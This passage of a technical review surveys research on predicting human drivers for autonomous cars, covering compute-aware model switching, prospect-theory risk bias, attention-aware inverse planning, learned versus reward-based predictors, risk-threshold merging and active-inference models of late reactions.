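| The driver keeps the same speed and heading | 1 |
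| The driver maximises a learned reward, expecting the car to keep its speed and heading | About 2 |
| The driver's plan is a best response to the car's, as in Sadigh and colleagues' planner | About 4 |

The car should switch from model 1 to model 2 if

*r*₂ − *r*₁ > *λ*(*T*₂ − *T*₁),

where *r* is the car's reward for the present step, *T* is the planning time and *λ* is the price of computing time. If the cheapest model takes 1 unit of time and the most expensive takes 4, the expensive one must add at least 0.3 to the reward when *λ* is 0.1, and 1.8 when *λ* is 0.6.

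Calculating *r*₂ exactly would require planning with the model that needs more computation, which would cancel the computation saved. The software instead estimates how much a better prediction of the driver would change the car's next action, and how much reward that change would add. For the better prediction, it uses what the driver has just done. In an emergency, it can switch directly to the model that needs the most computation, but it returns to the less demanding models one at a time.

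Sripathy and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenarios with 30 starting positions each. The car planned five steps ahead, which is half a second if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. In one scenario, the car has to merge into a gap that is too small unless the driver makes room. Only the slowest model to compute predicts that the driver will do so, but it has no advantage before or after the merge. By switching between models, the car earned nearly as much reward as with the slowest model alone and used much less computation. Given the models' relative planning times, switching can cut planning time by at most 75 per cent. A car that used the slowest model for a quarter of the steps and the fastest for the rest would cut it by 56 per cent, minus the time spent deciding when to switch.

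The saving can reduce safety if the car switches too late. In a scenario where the road narrows, a car with a high *λ* switched to the better model only when it was already heading for a collision. In the merge, waiting to switch lowered its reward. Sripathy and colleagues therefore recommend a low *λ* where safety is critical. They measured reward and didn't report collisions, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

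The switching rule is itself myopic, because it counts the gain from a better model over only one step. In the scenario where the car makes room for another driver, the car has to move at once but the driver enters the lane only later, so the rule undervalues the model that predicts the driver's entry. A very low *λ* compensated for this in that scenario, but Sripathy and colleagues warn that the problem remains in general.

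The method also assumes that the model requiring the most computation is the most accurate. That may be false on real roads, because Sadigh and colleagues' driver model reproduced lane changes on German motorways poorly. The car could then spend four times as long planning and get a worse prediction.

### Drivers who overestimate a small risk

The noisily rational model allows drivers to make mistakes, but when they choose between two actions, it always gives the one with the higher expected reward a probability of at least half. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied a decision where most people choose the action with the lower expected reward.

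In one study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Drivers who accelerated might run a red light and get a $500 ticket, while drivers who stopped would pay a fine for returning the car late. Most people chose to stop when the chance of a red light was 95 per cent, and most also chose to stop when it was 5 per cent, even though accelerating then had the higher expected reward.

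Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward *R* with a perceived value,

*v*(*R*) = *Rᵃ* for gains and −*k*(−*R*)ᵇ for losses,

and each probability *p* with a perceived weight,

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᶜ / (*p*ᶜ + (1 − *p*)ᶜ)^(1/*c*).

The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* lie between 0 and 1, and *c* can differ for gains and losses. If *k* is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The model rescales the weights to add up to 1, then applies the noisily rational rule to the perceived totals.

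Suppose the late fee is $30. Accelerating at a 5 per cent risk costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice. With *c* = 0.7, the driver perceives the 5 per cent as about 11 per cent. If the driver perceives money accurately, accelerating seems to cost $56 on average, and stopping looks better.

The risk-aware model matched people's choices much better than the noisily rational one at a 5 per cent risk, and the two did about equally well at 95 per cent. However, the risk-aware model has five more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same choices they fitted it to, which favours the more flexible model. People may also dislike running a red light for reasons other than the ticket. A reward function with that dislike as a feature could predict that they stop even if they judge the odds correctly.

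A short horizon can't explain the survey answers, because the question itself describes both fines and people make only one choice. On a real road it could, because a driver who looked only 5 seconds ahead would consider the ticket but not the late fee at the rental office, and so would stop. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing only the odds and keeping the timing of both fines the same. A driver who overestimates small risks would still respond in a distorted way to a change from 5 per cent to, say, 1 per cent.

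Kwon and colleagues also showed that the choice of model can affect how well a robot works with a person. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one that was worth 105 points but fell 80 per cent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but people built the stable one in 75 per cent of trials. The robot using the noisily rational model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the same cup as the person. When the robot used the risk-aware model, the ten participants finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

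### Drivers who overlook something

A driver may also plan well but leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who pays attention to only some of the objects in a scene and plans as if the others were not there. The value of attending to a set of objects *C* is

VOR(*C*) = *V*(*C*) − |*C*|,

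where *V*(*C*) is how well the resulting plan would work in the real scene and |*C*| is the number of objects in the set. A parked car that doesn't affect the best route therefore isn't worth attending to. Drivers also have habits. Someone who learned to drive in a warm place, for example, may tend to ignore ice. The model adds a bias *H*(*C*) for these habits, and the driver picks a set with probability proportional to exp[VOR(*C*) + *H*(*C*)].

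Attention-aware inverse planning estimates a driver's attentional biases from their actions. For each possible set of objects, it calculates how likely the recorded driving would be if the driver had attended to that set. It then weights each result by the probability of that set, adds the results, and looks for the biases that make the total highest.

Ordinary IRL can't always compensate for inattention by changing the reward. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice in a simple grid world, where a car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. They gave the IRL method the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise level and discount factor. The fitted driver still behaved differently from the original. It sometimes failed to reach the goal and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had used about equally.

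The discount factor was part of the fit, so the modeled driver could be made more short-sighted, but that did not solve the problem either. A driver who overlooks the ice fails to plan for a slip that could happen on the next move, which even a short horizon covers. A driver with a short horizon would plan for nearby ice but ignore everything far away, however noticeable it was.

On the road, a driver's inattention could also look like indifference to collisions. Suppose a driver moves into a lane without seeing a car in the blind spot. IRL will infer that the driver puts little weight on avoiding collisions and predict that the driver will keep moving over. A model of attention can predict that the driver will swerve back after noticing the car. Banerjee and colleagues' version can't do this yet because it fixes, at the start of each episode, what the driver notices.

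The tests used only simulated drivers that followed the same attention model. In the grid world, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour. The method also recovered biases in ten scenes from recorded traffic, using 12 minutes of simulated driving for each driver. In all these tests, the method was given the true reward. With real drivers, researchers would have to estimate the reward and the biases together, and the two could be hard to tell apart.

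### Learning to predict people without a reward

A neural network can learn to predict a driver's actions directly, with no assumption that the driver is planning. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with a reward-based driver model like Sadigh and colleagues'. In the simulation, two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead of an autonomous car. The car does best if it merges into the left lane in front of a human driver, who will slow down to let it in. The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and knows the car's plan, exactly as the reward-based model assumes.

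| How the car plans | Data about the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based driver model | The driver near a car that keeps a constant speed | Merged in front from the start and improved with data |
| Neural network | The same | Did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural network | The car's own encounters with the driver, collected as it learned | Did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural network | Also encounters with a car that already used the best plan | Matched the reward-based model with about ten times as much data |
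| No driver model, only trial and error | The car's own encounters | Did worse even with far more data |

Both kinds of driver model were trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road. These recordings contained no reactions to the car, so the network learned to predict the same driving whatever the car planned. The influence term in the car's gradient was therefore close to zero, and the car waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data did not help, because the car never tried to merge and so never recorded the driver making room. The reward-based model predicted that the driver would slow down, even though its training data contained no examples of this, because it includes a penalty for closeness.

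Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways to break the model's assumptions. For example, the driver might plan only one step ahead, have blind spots, or panic when a car came close behind. The reward-based model again did better with little data. The network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it, even with much more data.

This robustness was partly luck. One simulated driver aggressively tried to stay in front of the car. The reward-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the car merged in front. The merge was not the best plan over five steps, but it earned more reward in the long run, so the wrong prediction cancelled out the error caused by the car's short horizon. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually do better, and that in other situations a wrong driver model could make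 a short-horizon planner worse.

The reward-based model also transferred better when both models were trained on the original driver and tested on the altered ones. But some of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging easier. The scores measured the car's reward, not the accuracy of its predictions, so they can't show which model described the drivers better. All the drivers were simulated, and each was still mostly a planner with a reward function. Real drivers may fit that description less closely.

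The evidence from people is less favourable to reward models. In the highway game described earlier, behaviour cloning predicted players' next actions better than any reward-based method. That test used recordings of players in the same game, so the network never had to predict how players react to a car that behaves in a new way. The two results are compatible, because a network has the advantage in situations its recordings cover but may lose it to a reward model when the car does something they don't include.

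### Acting only when the risk is too high

After the motorway test, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink developed a rival model in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024). Each modelled driver keeps to a plan until the risk of a collision becomes too high. The model drops the assumption that drivers keep looking for the best response.

1. The driver plans a path that is comfortable and close to the preferred speed.
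2. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, which reveal something about the other driver's plan.
3. From these, the driver forms a belief about where the other car could be in the near future. The belief is less certain if the other car has been behaving inconsistently.
4. The driver's perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.
5. If the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it down. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver plans a return to normal driving.

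The model still includes some optimisation over a limited horizon. It differs from receding-horizon planning mainly in when drivers replan. In receding-horizon planning they replan at every step, whereas here they may do nothing for several seconds and then brake. Neither driver is the leader, because each responds to the other's movements. In an earlier version, described in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, changing the thresholds made a simulated driver look more aggressive or more cautious.

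Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with nine pairs of people in a driving simulator. Each pair drove towards a point where their two roads merged, and would have collided if neither had changed speed. They could only accelerate or brake, and neither had right of way. Each pair drove 11 starting conditions 10 times each, for a total of 990 trials. The researchers fitted two thresholds to each driver and ran the model through the same number of trials.

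| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 28 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

Among both human and modeled drivers, the one farther ahead was more likely to merge first. The model also reproduced how people used the pedals, holding one acceleration for a while and then changing to another.

The thresholds account for differences between the drivers in a pair. In one pair, the fitted upper threshold was 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. As the risk rises, the left driver usually acts first, which lowers the risk before the right driver needs to act. In the recordings, the left driver contributed more to avoiding a collision. A reward-based model could also fit this pair by giving the left driver a higher collision weight, but it would normally predict continuous small adjustments, not long periods of constant acceleration.

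The results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the motorway test. The model reproduced the same experiment the researchers had fitted it to, and it did not have to handle steering or traffic rules. The researchers also chose ten other parameters by hand, including the planning horizon, but found that the exact values made little difference to the results. After a misunderstanding, the model sometimes brought a car to a complete stop, which people never did. Fitting the model to recorded traffic would also be difficult, because a driver who doesn't act reveals only that the risk stayed below the threshold.

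### Why drivers react late

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer, and to reduce their uncertainty. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model how drivers respond to sudden danger. The modelled driver scores each plan by its expected free energy, which is lower when the plan leads to preferred outcomes or useful information. The preferred outcomes include keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and not crashing, so this part of the score closely resembles a reward function.

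The rest of the model differs more from Sadigh and colleagues'. The driver doesn't know the other car's plan. The driver estimates that car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow, and can't detect very slow growth. The driver then imagines many paths the other car might take, mostly ones that obey traffic rules. If the other car starts to break a rule, the driver treats other violations as plausible too.

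The driver also doesn't replan at every step. At each moment the software calculates a surprise *ε*, which is higher the worse the present plan now looks, and adds it to a running total:

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + *gε*ₜ,

where *g* is a constant. The driver looks for a completely new plan only when *E* reaches a threshold. In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly. The driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise. Moving a foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds more, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

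A short horizon can't explain this kind of delay. A receding-horizon driver who replans every 0.1 seconds reacts at the next step to any danger within the horizon, and a longer horizon makes the driver react earlier. Researchers who fit only the horizon may therefore mistake a driver's slow reactions for a short horizon.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour in two situations. In the first, a car ahead brakes, and the model's reaction times grow with the initial gap, as human reaction times do in a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The second comes from a British simulator study in which an oncoming car swerved towards the participant's lane. When the car cut across steeply, most participants avoided it by steering towards the opposite lane. When it entered their lane only partly, they steered towards the roadside. At an angle in between, most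 participants crashed, as did the model.

According to the model, drivers crash in this case because they can't tell where the other car will go and expect it to return to its lane. They also crash partly because they compare too few plans, which is a separate limit from how far ahead they look. When Schumann and colleagues let the modelled driver consider ten times as many plans, the collision rate fell from 82 to 52 per cent. But when the oncoming car entered the lane only partly, the modelled driver steered at least half a second later than people did.

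They then tested the model, without changing its parameters, on data from a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned into the participant's path at an intersection. They report that it reproduced the main effects there. This is a stronger test than fitting the same data, and Siebinga and colleagues' merging model has not yet been tested this way. But the other car followed a fixed path in all three situations, so the tests don't show how well the model predicts two drivers reacting to each other.

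*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to estimate a driver's alertness and whether things are going better or worse than expected. The paper reports only simulations, so it adds no evidence about how well the model predicts real drivers.

### What companies use

Four of the seven researchers behind the 2025 active-inference model work at Waymo, the robotaxi company. The researchers say such models could be used in simulated tests and as a human benchmark for automated vehicles. Waymo's involvement shows that it is interested in models of human planning, but not that its cars use this one to predict other drivers.

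Research simulators can work without modelling each driver as a planner. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests with GPUDrive, a simulator that can run scenes from Waymo's public recordings, most cars repeat their recorded movements. The remaining car is driven by a neural network trained by trial and error to earn a reward. Once trained, the network chooses actions directly, without searching for a plan at each step. Cars that repeat recordings can't respond to an unexpected manoeuvre, so they are a poor test of whether a driver would yield.

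Motional's TreeIRL planner uses a learned reward only to choose the autonomous car's own path, not to predict other drivers. None of this work shows which predictors robotaxis used in 2025 and 2026, or whether any of them still contained a reward-based model of other drivers.

### Choosing between data and assumptions

A company with recordings of millions of ordinary merges has good reason to train a predictor on them directly, because it then doesn't have to guess which features drivers care about, how far ahead they look or who reacts to whom. Errors in those guesses caused many of the failures described so far. The case for training directly on recordings is weaker for dangerous situations. Schumann and colleagues point out that collision avoidance is often under-represented in driving data, which makes human-like reactions hard to learn from data alone.

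The recordings also show people responding to the cars of the time. If a new planner edges into gaps that human drivers would leave alone, a trained predictor has few examples of how people react. A reward model still gives a definite prediction, because it assumes the driver wants to avoid a crash and keep up speed as before. That prediction may be wrong, as it was for Swamy and colleagues' aggressive driver, and the car may act on it with too much confidence.

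Swamy and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a reward model where data are scarce and a more flexible predictor where they are plentiful. The car could also track its confidence in the reward model, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does, and leave more room when a driver surprises it. A fair comparison would train both kinds of predictor on ordinary merges, then test how well they predict people's reactions to a kind of merge neither had seen.
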